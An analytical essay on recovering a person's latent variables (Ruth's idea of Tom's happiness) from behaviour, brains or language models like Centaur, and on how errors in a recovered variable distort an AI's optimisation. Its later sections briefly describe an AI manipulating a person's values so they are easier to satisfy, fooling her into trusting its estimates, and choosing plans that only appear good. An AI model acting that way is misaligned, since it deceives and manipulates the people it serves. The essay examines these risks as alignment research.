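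Godman (2024), in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, describes a dilemma for psychology. Latent variables derived from comparisons between people may be useful for classifying and predicting, but psychologists usually think of the things they study as belonging to individuals. Similarly, a variable that explains the pooled answers of a community may not be in any member's world model. To show that a particular person uses it, a researcher would need repeated data from that person.

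### Shared and private latents

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which different minds must share a variable. A related question is whether researchers can look inside two minds and tell which variables they share. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for AI agents built on language models. In the paper's example, two agents decide how to get to an airport. The first cares about luggage and speed and chooses a car, while the second cares about speed and punctuality and takes a train. Speed is the shared latent, while luggage and punctuality are private.

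The proof assumes that the latents produce the agents' internal states through an unknown smooth function that loses no information. It also assumes that this function varies enough to identify from the data which latents affect which states. Researchers fit a model with as few links as possible between latents and states. For any two agents, the fitted model separates the latents that affect both from those that affect only one, and shows which agents each latent affects, up to relabelling.

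The result separates groups of latents but not necessarily the latents within a group. If Ruth and Tom's sister both track his energy and sociability, the method might still return mixtures of the two, such as u and v. Adding a third friend who tracks only his energy would help, because energy would then be the only latent that Ruth and this friend share.

This would be difficult to apply to people, since researchers can read all of an artificial agent's internal state but only a small part of a brain's. "Shared" here also means only that one quantity affects both agents. Ruth and Tom's sister could have the same concept of happiness but different beliefs about how happy Tom is, which would be two separate latents. They could also have different concepts but react to the same bad news, which would look like a shared latent.

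Even people who share a model can disagree. Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, separates disagreements caused by different world models from those caused by using the same model differently. People may differ in which evidence they trust, how many alternatives they keep in mind, how much it takes to change their minds and how far ahead they look. For example, Ruth might trust her feeling that something is wrong with Tom, while his sister trusts his record of good sleep. Over time, these habits affect what each of them notices, so their models can also drift apart.

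Takahashi suggests that people first use the same settings and, if they still disagree, look for an observation that their models predict differently. The proposal is sensible, but Takahashi offers no experiments, and agreement on one question wouldn't show that two people have the same model. The settings may also be hard to separate from values. Takahashi describes looking further ahead as giving more weight to long-term consequences, which could be a difference in what people care about.

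### When models conflict

Ruth's two ideas of happiness could also belong to two people. Suppose Ruth thinks of happiness as cheerfulness in company, and Tom's sister thinks of it as satisfaction with life. Both want Tom to be happy, but when he is offered the lonely job abroad, Ruth wants him to stay and his sister wants him to go. They ask an AI to help.

If values depend on each person's own model, the two women want different things and neither is mistaken. The AI would have to look for a compromise, such as a similar job closer to home. It should also tell them they are using the word differently, because they probably haven't noticed.

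If values depend on the community's model, there may be a single right answer. Suppose most English speakers, or a language model trained on their writing, would say that happiness is satisfaction with life. Then the AI would tell Ruth that she is wrong about what she wants, much as the doctor corrected the patient. Such a correction seems acceptable for arthritis but presumptuous for happiness. The community may also have no answer, like the people in Guatemala who disagreed about hot and cold medicines. Or Ruth and Tom's sister may belong to communities with different answers.

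If values depend only on what people share, the AI can rely on the cases where both women agree. They agree that Tom is happy if he is both cheerful and satisfied, and unhappy if he is neither. These cases are a safe basis for some decisions, but the AI can't use them to decide about the job. People also share less as the group grows. If each person independently had a 90% chance of accepting any given distinction, two people would share 81% of the distinctions, but ten would share only 35%.

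The individual position seems the best of these, provided it includes people's willingness to defer. It can explain why Ruth would want a metallurgist to check her ring without requiring her to accept a majority's view of happiness. Researchers could test where her deference ends by telling her that experts disagree with her. Burge's patient gave up his belief and asked what else might be wrong with his thigh, but Ruth might instead reply that the psychologists are talking about something other than what she wants for Tom, in which case an AI that used their definition would pursue the wrong thing.

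## Can a language model stand in for the human world model?

Even if Ruth's values depend on her own world model, she probably shares most of that model with other people. She and others would expect bad news or a lost wallet to affect Tom's mood in much the same way. Large language models learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, including millions of descriptions of how somebody's friend is feeling. To predict such text well, a language model may have to represent the variables the writers had in mind.

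If a language model can stand in for the human world model, researchers could study it instead of a brain. They can record every number inside it, copy it, change one part and run it again from the same starting point. Writing is better evidence than phone calls in one respect, because people write about latent variables directly. Ruth's calls fit models A and B equally well, but a written message that Tom has been happy most of this month would favour model A.

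A language model could predict people's answers without organising concepts as people do. It could also organise concepts as people do without using the same variables to work out its answers. Most of the evidence so far is about how well models predict people's answers.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a model designed to predict behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. They collected a data set, Psych-101, from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next.

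They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They kept Llama's weights fixed, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained only those. Nearly all the information about the world in Centaur therefore comes from Llama.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest and on experiments not in Psych-101. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better.

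| | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave every actual choice a probability of 64%. The cognitive models, psychologists' standard mathematical models of particular tasks, scored 0.56, which corresponds to 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare the two.

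Centaur can also act as a participant, with its own earlier choices in the transcript instead of a person's. In a task with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In another task, both simulated and real participants varied in their strategies. Some repeated choices that had been rewarded, some planned ahead using the structure of the task, and others mixed the two.

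### What was Centaur using?

Good predictions can come from regularities that have little to do with the task. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines and repeats their last choice 84% of the time. A program that used only this habit to predict their choices would score 0.44, the same as Centaur's average, with no information about what the machines pay or even that they are slot machines.

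*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the transcript left out the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when the transcript left out the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered versions of the four tasks it had predicted best. One version removed the instructions, another removed everything except the choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained.

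Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The false order is weak evidence for this, because the transcript still described the trials and showed a person pressing more than one key. A good predictor of that person should have ignored an order the person was plainly not following. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence, because the text no longer contained anything about the task to understand. But Centaur predicted best with the full, correct text in every task, so it was using the instructions or the description of the trials to some extent.

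Centaur also has trouble when it has to produce a whole session by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a harder test than predicting the next choice. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates swap after 50 trials. A program that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials and wrong when they switch. If the same program plays by itself, it may never switch, even after the rates swap.

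Centaur's simulated participants switched only weakly after the swap, and some never did. Llama without the extra training switched more convincingly, although it was worse at predicting single choices. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not people, so the result compares Centaur with people only indirectly. In a second task, real participants explored more when they had more trials left to benefit from what they learned, and Centaur did not reproduce this. That seems to conflict with the exploration Binz and colleagues reported in the same kind of task, but the two studies used different measures, and a simulation can match people on one measure without matching them on another. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often participants chose the better machine as fewer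 trials remained.

Namazova and colleagues also point out that the original comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur's predictions can adapt to each person because its input includes their earlier choices. Some of its advantage may therefore come from identifying the type of participant, which doesn't show that it has a better account of how people choose.

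### Prediction without a theory

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behavior is a sign that a model shares their cognitive mechanisms, since the match could come from how the training data are organised.

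*Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human minds and behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times and found them very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it. Both findings could be right, since a model can be uncertain about the same choices as people without sharing the limits that slow people down.

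These objections matter more to someone looking for Ruth's latent variables than to someone who wants a simulator. If Centaur can easily reproduce a list of a hundred digits, it doesn't need the variables that people use to cope with limited memory.

Binz and colleagues described Centaur as a tool for finding a theory, not as a theory itself. In their example, people chose between two products using four expert ratings, where some experts were more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, was given the data and proposed that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not, and found that people had followed a reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies fitted as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7 to Centaur's 72.5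 on a measure where lower is better.

This is a good use of a predictor, because Centaur revealed that there was something left to explain, and the resulting explanation was one a person could read. But the equation and Centaur fit equally well despite working very differently inside, so we can't tell from the fit whether people average two strategies or do something else that gives the same result.

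### A partial reply

Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that the broader programme was not refuted but that the burden of proof had shifted.

The closest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter et al., September 2026), written by a group that includes three of Centaur's authors and one of the critics who worked with Namazova. The group accepts that Centaur differs from people in some ways, and asks whether the model is still good enough to use for discovering theories.

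Jagadish and colleagues used a program in which AI agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, keep two rival theories of how people choose between products. In each cycle, the agents design experiments for which the theories make different predictions, Centaur simulates the participants, and the agents rewrite whichever theory did worse. After 25 cycles, the researchers tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose a product were typically off by about 14 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.021). The two textbook rules the program had started from were off by about 33 and 40 points.

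Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator used this way only needs to get the differences between the theories right. That is plausible, and it explains how Centaur can be both inaccurate and useful. They also say this task suited Centaur because it resembled one in the training data and because each choice was independent of the last, so there was no sequence of choices to exploit. They recommend switching to human participants when the theories start to make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data.

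The result also does not determine the latent variables. In the best theory from Centaur, a person goes through the ratings in order of reliability and stops if one shows a large enough difference. The same program, run on human data, produced theories in which a person adds up weighted ratings, with an error of 0.018. These theories describe different mental processes, but the ten experiments barely distinguish between them.

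### Do language models organise concepts as people do?

Agreement with people about how things are related is closer to what an outsider needs than agreement about slot machines. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task from the THINGS project to GPT-3.5, using object names, and to Gemini Pro Vision, using pictures. They collected 4.7 million judgments about the same 1,854 objects that people had judged. They used these judgments to derive 66 dimensions, most of which were easy to name. The models' dimensions resembled people's, but the models relied more on an object's category and less on its appearance than people did.

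This is strong evidence that language models learn which objects people find similar, but weaker evidence about the dimensions themselves. Du and colleagues found those dimensions with the same kind of algorithm that researchers had used on people. If the algorithm's constraints produce the wrong axes for people, they could produce the same wrong axes for the models.

How well models match people depends on the kind of knowledge involved. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT and Google models. The models matched people best on features that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They did worse on sensory features and worst on movement, such as how much an object involves the hands or feet. Models that had learned from images did better on visual features. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and later ones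 have learned from far more images, so the gap on visual features may have narrowed.

Ruth's idea of happiness probably depends less on movement than her idea of a flower does, which is encouraging for using a language model to stand in for her world model. But she also recognises Tom's moods from his posture and tone of voice, and may have no words for what she notices.

Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) looked at finer distinctions, using classic data on how people sort things into categories. Language models formed broad categories much like people's, but did worse at judging which members were typical, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Storing a category more compactly means losing some of the differences among its members. By the researchers' measure, the models compress more efficiently than people, who keep distinctions that seem wasteful but may be useful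 for other purposes. A model could therefore group "content", "cheerful" and "relieved" together, as Ruth would, but lose the differences that determine which one she wants for Tom.

Brain data agree with the behavioral data. Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn captions of photographs into lists of numbers, then used the numbers to predict fMRI activity in people who looked at the photographs. The predictions were good in higher visual areas, which therefore seem to carry much of the information in a caption. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted fMRI data from 94 people better than Llama's did. But both studies made their predictions with weighted sums of the model's variables. A weighted sum can undo any rotation of those variables, so good predictions don't show that the individual variables match the brain's.

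### Would different minds converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In one test, they gave pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether items that were close together in one network were also close together in the other. The match was closer for more capable language models, but the best score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huh and colleagues leave open how much of the gap is noise.

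If the hypothesis is right and human brains are subject to the same pressure, a language model's representation of Tom should increasingly resemble Ruth's. But convergence here means that two networks represent the same things as similar to each other, so a network with variables for Tom's energy and sociability would count as fully converged with one that has u and v.

The agreement may also arise because people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so both kinds of network learned from the same human interests and categories. The bias toward simple solutions that many networks share could also contribute. An AI trained mainly on protein structures or telescope data might organise information quite differently.

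This objection weakens the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality more than the idea that they can stand in for people, because human categories are useful in a stand-in. But it also means that the agreement depends on how companies happen to train their models, and an AI that later learns mostly from its own experiments could drift away from it.

### A model can predict without the expected variables

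Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) developed a way to check whether a network that predicts well has learned the variables we would expect. They train the network further on a small amount of data for a new task that depends on those variables, then look at how it generalises. A network that already represents the variables should learn the new task easily and generalise correctly from the small amount of data.

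One of their networks learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately. Gravity explains these orbits, so Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the gravitational force. It failed to generalise as Newton's law would, and the laws implied by its predictions made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. In the board game Othello, their networks tended to treat different positions as the same if they had the same legal next moves. The smallest model of Tom's moods merged his sad and lonely days for the same reason.

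A network can have the variables and still fail this test if the extra training doesn't use them. But the test does show that accurate prediction is not a reason to assume the network has them.

In *PsyWorld*, Qin, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used data on 313 people who had filled in questionnaires about stress, anxiety, depression and motivation and played a game. The players moved between virtual rooms, collected coins and could teleport. The researchers trained a small neural network, not a language model, on 240 of these people. For 48 of the others, the network predicted the next type of action correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for always guessing the most common action.

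The network summarises each change in the game with one of a set of learned codes, and it used 19 of them. Qin and colleagues tested whether how often people's play produced each code was associated with their scores on seven questionnaire scales. About seven of these 133 tests would pass the usual threshold by chance, and after correcting for this, they found no significant associations. The result gives no evidence that any code represents something like anxiety, though weak associations could have gone undetected. It doesn't count against the design of the codes, which were meant to describe changes in the game, not personality.

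The codes also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which was 90.1% without them. The network missed most of the times people teleported, but these were too rare to affect the average much. If a rare action is the one that shows what somebody fears, 90% accuracy may be a poor measure of whether the network has captured it.

### Questionnaires for machines

Some researchers have tried to find a language model's latent variables by giving it personality tests. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) checked whether models' answers have the same structure as people's. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, varying how random the models' output was.

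One questionnaire should produce six factors, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. People's answers fitted this structure only moderately well, but items meant to measure the same factor mostly grouped together. The same analysis gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and never reached a solution for GPT-4. On the second questionnaire, about traits such as cruelty and entitlement, neither model's answers to different items shared enough variance to justify looking for any factor. Peereboom and colleagues could not analyse GPT-4 Turbo at all because it gave the same answer to some items every time.

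An average score would have hidden all this, because a model always gives answers that can be averaged. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that these questionnaires don't measure the same things in models as in people, and that the traits may not exist in the models.

The models may still have a variable for extraversion. In people, the factors come from differences between individuals. The 400 sets of answers from one model differ mainly because of random sampling, which is more like asking one person the same questions 400 times. A model could have no extraversion of its own and still represent Tom's accurately enough to predict whether he will enjoy a party. For an outsider studying Ruth, only the model's variable for other people's extraversion matters, and a personality test given to the model is not designed to find it.

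### Reading variables out of a network

Researchers can look for such a variable directly. They give a language model many descriptions of people, record its internal activity, and train a probe, a simple program that predicts from this activity whether each person is happy. If the probe works on new descriptions, the activity contains information about whether the person is happy. But the model may not be using that information, as with the mice whose brains represented several strategies at once.

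Because researchers have full access to the network, they can push its activity in the direction the probe found and see whether the model starts to write about Tom as if he were happier. Nobody can change Ruth's belief about Tom's mood as precisely.

Even so, the rotation problem can remain. Let z₁ be Tom's energy and z₂ his sociability, and suppose a network predicts how much he laughs in company, z₁ + z₂, and how far he runs alone, z₁ − z₂. A probe for energy works perfectly. When researchers raise the energy variable it finds by 1, both predictions rise by 1, as they should if Tom has more energy. A probe for u, the separate disposition to laugh, also works perfectly. Raising u by 1 raises predicted laughter by √2 and leaves predicted running unchanged, as expected. Both pairs of variables pass the test, and researchers would not be able to choose between them by doing more interventions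 of this sort.

The theorems about interventions give a stronger result under the assumption that each intervention changes one true latent variable. Researchers can change anything in a network, but they don't know which directions count as one variable, so they need other evidence, such as which quantities the rest of the network handles separately. If reading that Tom slept badly lowers only z₁, and reading that he moved to a new town lowers only z₂, then energy and sociability describe the network more simply than u and v do. Nonlinear steps inside the network can also favour one set of axes, as Yamins and Nayebi argue.

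Binz and colleagues suggest studying Centaur with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This makes the features easier to name, but the method again assumes sparsity, which can lead to the wrong axes when several causes affect everything at once.

If researchers found the variable a language model uses for Tom's happiness, they would have a well-specified guess about Ruth. To test it, they could tell Ruth and the model that Tom smiles out of politeness, then check whether both change their answers to the same other questions. Binz and colleagues also propose using a model's internal variables as hypotheses for new experiments with people. The researchers who studied the foraging animals had to invent candidate variables themselves. Here they could take candidates from the model, but they would still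 need evidence from Ruth.

### Whose model would it be?

A language model learns from many authors, and they disagree. Suppose half of them think that a quiet man who is satisfied with his life is happy, and say so 90% of the time, while the other half say so 10% of the time. A model with no information about the current author would give "happy" a probability of 50%, which matches neither group.

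A good predictor would do better by inferring which group the author belongs to. After one statement in which the author calls such a man happy, it should assign a 90% probability to the author being in the first group, and a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% to the author making the same judgment next time. After two such statements, the probability of the same judgment rises to 89%. To predict this well, the model has to contain both ideas of happiness and some means of choosing between them. Researchers who look inside it for a single happiness variable might find either idea, or a mixture of the two, depending on the text they give it.

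Centaur's simulated participants show a similar spread, with some planning ahead and others repeating what worked. Peereboom and colleagues ask whether a language model is more like a population or a single average person, and treat it as a population in their analysis. If Centaur is a population, it represents people unevenly, since Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and contains little information about how participants differ, such as their age or personality.

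Companies train their language models further to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant, so most users get that character's answers rather than those of the population or an average. This training may be why GPT-4 Turbo's answers to some of the personality items didn't vary. If an outsider asks such an assistant whether Tom is happy, the reply may reflect what the company rewarded in training more than what any of the original authors would have said.

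The outsider could instead give the model Ruth's own messages and have it predict what she would write next, so that the prediction is at least about the right person. If she has often written about Tom, the model may learn that she thinks of happiness as cheerfulness in company. But she may never have mentioned what she would want for him if he were offered a job abroad. The model then has to rely on what other people who write like her have said, and its answer may still match her style and sound completely confident.

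## How exact must the recovery be before values can be defined on it?

An outsider who studied Ruth's behavior, her brain or a language model trained on her messages might find something close to her variable for Tom's happiness, but probably not the variable itself. An AI acting for her would then use a slightly wrong variable. How much this matters depends on the kind of error and on how strongly the AI optimizes the variable.

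### Errors that do no harm

Suppose Ruth rates Tom's happiness h from 0 to 10 and cares about its average, while the outsider has recovered s = h³. Because h is the cube root of s, the outsider can rewrite anything Ruth values about h in terms of s. Given a choice for Tom between a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 8, Ruth would take the certain 5, because the gamble averages 4. But an AI that maximized the average of s would take the gamble, which averages 256 on that scale, while the certain option scores 125. The outsider could learn how s curves relative to h by asking a few questions about gambles, and could learn which end of the scale means happier by asking one question.

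Rotation can be harmless too. Let z₁ now be Tom's satisfaction with life and z₂ his cheerfulness in company, and suppose Ruth scores outcomes as 3z₁ + z₂. Her score is (4u + 2v)/√2 in terms of the rotated variables u and v. An AI that had only u and v could learn these weights from her ratings and rank every outcome as she does, without finding out which variables she uses. Rotation does harm when the AI mistakes one rotated variable for the one she cares about.

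*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proves a general result of this kind about people who rate an AI's behavior based on what they believe it did. In an early experiment the paper cites, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes credited it with grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Given the raters' belief that the hand had grasped the ball, an AI could assign the credit to grasping.

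In this model, a person's score for an outcome is a weighted sum of its features, and their rating is the same sum applied to the features they believe are present. If the AI knows the features and the beliefs, and the beliefs vary enough, the ratings determine the person's values. For example, suppose Ruth thinks Tom is exactly as satisfied as he is cheerful on every evening she rates. The AI can then learn from her ratings only that the two weights add up to 4, so weights of 1 and 3 would fit as well as 3 and 1. A rating from one evening when she thinks he is satisfied but not cheerful would be enough to determine both weights.

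Lang and Forré also show that the AI's features can differ from the person's, as long as a linear translation turns the AI's features into the person's and also fits the person's beliefs about what they see. This requires much less than finding the person's own variables. So far, they have only proposed taking the features from inside a large AI model.

### A variable tilted by 30 degrees

Now suppose that Ruth values only z₁, Tom's satisfaction, and the AI has a single variable that leans towards his cheerfulness:

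t = z₁ cos 30° + z₂ sin 30° ≈ 0.87z₁ + 0.5z₂

In Tom's ordinary life, z₁ and z₂ are independent and have equal variance, so t has a correlation of 0.87 with z₁ and explains 75% of the variance in z₁, which is very good for prediction.

The AI then tries to make t as large as possible. Its resources are limited, and cheerfulness is ten times easier to move than satisfaction, perhaps because parties are easier to arrange than a fulfilling career. It can reach any combination with

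z₁² + (z₂/10)² ≤ R².

Writing w for z₂/10 turns this limit into a circle of radius R, and t becomes 0.87z₁ + 5w. The point on the circle with the highest t has

z₁ = R × 0.87 / √(0.87² + 5²) ≈ 0.17R,

with z₂ at almost 10R. Tom ends up wildly cheerful, with 17% of the satisfaction he could have had. If cheerfulness had been no easier to move than satisfaction, the same variable would have achieved 87%.

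For a tilt of θ, the AI reaches z₁ = R/√(1 + 100 tan²θ):

| Tilt | Correlation with z₁ | Share of the possible z₁ reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.9998 | 99% |
| 5° | 0.996 | 75% |
| 10° | 0.985 | 49% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 17% |

Reaching 90% would require a tilt below 3°, or a correlation of about 0.999. Researchers who study people rarely have a record of the true variable, so they usually could not check whether a recovery was that accurate.

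This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In his post on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski gives the law as the reason the problem is hard, reading it as an argument that an approximate value function is almost never good enough, because it has to be quite close to the real one before optimising it gives people what they want. One commenter found this odd, since people's values may not be precise enough for anything to approximate. That objection is fair for Ruth if she has two ideas of happiness, but the calculation shows that Demski's worry applies even when the target is perfectly precise.

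But Goodhart's law does not always apply. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model optimisation as selecting the cases where the measure is highest. If the goal and the measure's error are both Gaussian and the goal varies more, stricter selection keeps raising the goal. On the 2.3% of Tom's days when t is more than two standard deviations above average, his satisfaction averages 2.1 standard deviations above its own mean. The correlation between t and his satisfaction on those days is only about 0.5, but Ruth would still be very happy with the result. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. They also construct a harmful one, in which the error is occasionally enormous, mostly when the goal is low, and stricter selection drives the goal towards its minimum.

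So an AI that only picked among Tom's usual kinds of evening could safely use t. The harm comes from creating evenings unlike any he has had. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds a remedy on this idea by proving a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when an AI optimises a correlated measure. The bound is higher when the AI avoids situations that were rare under the original behavior. Suppose R is 5 standard deviations, and the AI keeps the combined change in z₁ and z₂ within 2. It then raises Tom's satisfaction by 1.7, about a third of what was possible, compared with 0.85 if it pushes as hard as it can.

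### Errors about the person

The AI may also get its variable wrong because it misunderstands how Ruth makes choices. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of human choice has to be for an AI to infer someone's rewards. They proved that a tiny error in the model can make the inferred rewards arbitrarily wrong if someone tailors the error to the data set. They also proved that, if choices respond smoothly enough to rewards, the expected squared error in the inferred reward weights is at most proportional to the error in the model. Their experiments with simulated and real human data agreed with the second result. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong type of irrationality impaired inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

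But a small error in the weights can have large consequences. The tilted variable's weights, 0.87 and 0.5, are a squared distance of only 0.27 from the correct weights of 1 and 0, yet Tom loses 83% of his possible satisfaction because of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small disagreements in this way, so they bound the error in the weights rather than the harm.

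A likely source of such errors is confusing means with ends, since people often choose things for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states, which we can picture as Tom's climbing hobby. A day of hard climbing is worth −1 point to him, and reaching the summit the next day is worth 100. He then has to wait about 100 ordinary days, worth 0 each, for another chance. If he climbs whenever he can, he gains 99 points every 102 days, or nearly 1 a day.

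Suppose an AI sees Tom choose to climb and wrongly credits the climbing day with 5 points. By the AI's scoring, the full cycle earns about 1 point a day, while climbing forever without reaching the summit earns 5 points a day. The AI would therefore keep Tom on the slope, where he actually loses a point every day, the worst outcome available. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this small world any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, has this result if the final reward is large and rare enough. They also show that a standard way of learning rewards from choices can produce the confusion. They expect the problem in more realistic settings but have not proved it there.

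### When the variable refers to nothing

The tilted variable at least measures something about Tom. Some variables have nothing to measure, such as the happiness of ghosts in Wentworth's original argument. This may seem harmless, because if there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy. Demski therefore makes the example harder. He imagines someone who, like almost everyone they know, tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy. Ghosts are also their explanation of why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. When this person learns that there are no ghosts, they could respond in several ways:

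- They could give up the explanations and keep the values, so that lying and murder are still wrong.
- They could give up every value they had explained by ghosts. They would still enjoy beauty and dancing, but would no longer care much about truth, family or hard work.
- They could keep some values and drop others, perhaps by asking which ones they would have come to hold without the belief in ghosts.

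An AI with a perfect model of this person could predict their response. But Demski's believer would not trust their own first reaction and would want to work out what they would think if they were wiser, so acting on the prediction would give them something they don't endorse. A commenter objected that most people would carry on protecting their families, because few of their motives really depend on ghosts. That is probably true, but the commenter is only predicting that people would choose the first response, and the believer is unsure whether they should choose it.

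One could instead impose a general rule, such as replacing each of the person's variables with the closest match in the AI's model. Demski objects that there may be no good match, in which case he would want the AI to fail gracefully rather than use a poor one. He also argues that if a hidden variable may not exist objectively, only the person's own standards can determine what counts as a better account of it. He proposes that AIs maximise values using models that, "according to human beliefs, track the things we care about well".

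The AI can still know things the person doesn't. Ruth might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge Tom's depression better than she can, and she could come to trust an AI in the same way. But she has to believe that its estimates follow Tom's actual condition. If they only had to match her own, the AI could succeed by fooling her.

Demski's proposal seems right for ghosts, where there is no fact about their happiness for anyone else to appeal to. It is less reassuring about Tom. Demski asks for a "robust" correlation, which in the tilted example must survive the AI's attempts to raise its own score. Ruth can't check this by watching Tom's ordinary life, though she might reasonably think that a variable with a correlation of 0.87 tracks his satisfaction well.

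### Acting without a full recovery

Perhaps the AI could avoid these problems without recovering Ruth's model exactly, by keeping several candidate models, with a probability for each, and acting only where they agree. Suppose one candidate is tilted 30° towards cheerfulness and another 30° away from it. The AI scores each plan under both candidates, judges it by the lower score, and chooses the best plan on that basis. Any change in cheerfulness lowers one of the two scores, so the AI leaves cheerfulness alone and reaches z₁ = R, even though both candidates are wrong. Averaging the scores is riskier. If the AI gave 90% probability to the first candidate and maximised the weighted average, it would reach only z₁ = 0.21R.

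Requiring the candidates to agree protects Ruth only if they have different faults. If they are tilted 20° and 30° in the same direction, the cautious AI reaches 0.26R. Adding more candidates makes a shared fault less likely, but it also leaves fewer plans that they all support. If one candidate defines happiness as satisfaction and another as cheerfulness, they give different answers about whether Tom should take the lonely job abroad, so the AI does nothing and the offer may expire.

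Demski points out that uncertainty also creates a bad incentive. An AI that has to maximise Ruth's values while unsure of them can do well by changing them into something easier to satisfy. For example, it might persuade her that only cheerfulness matters, then arrange parties to make her cheerful. One remedy is for the AI to serve only her current values, but its goal then changes whenever her values do, so it may undo its earlier work. Another is to have it plan as if it could not influence her values. Someone would then have to decide which influences count as manipulation, and the AI's plans may fail because it does influence her.

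The AI could also ask Ruth about the cases where its candidates differ. If it described the plan full of parties and the plan that makes Tom's life more satisfying, her answer would rule out t. This takes her time, and it works only if she understands the options and the wording doesn't shape her answer. It can also fail if the AI searches for plans she will approve of, since it may find ones that only look good to her. Choosing questions for how well they separate the candidates would be safer.

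Repeated correction has some theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about many attributes of the world but can tell an AI about only some of them. They show that the person can benefit by regularly updating the AI's objective as the world changes. But the person has to notice what is getting worse, and Ruth can't see Tom's satisfaction directly.

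Finally, the AI could recover only the variables that a decision affects. This follows from Wentworth's lazy evaluation, and it suits small decisions. To choose a restaurant for Ruth and Tom, an AI needs to know what they like to eat, not what Ruth thinks happiness is. But someone still has to know which variables the decision affects. The approach also saves less work as the AI's decisions get bigger.

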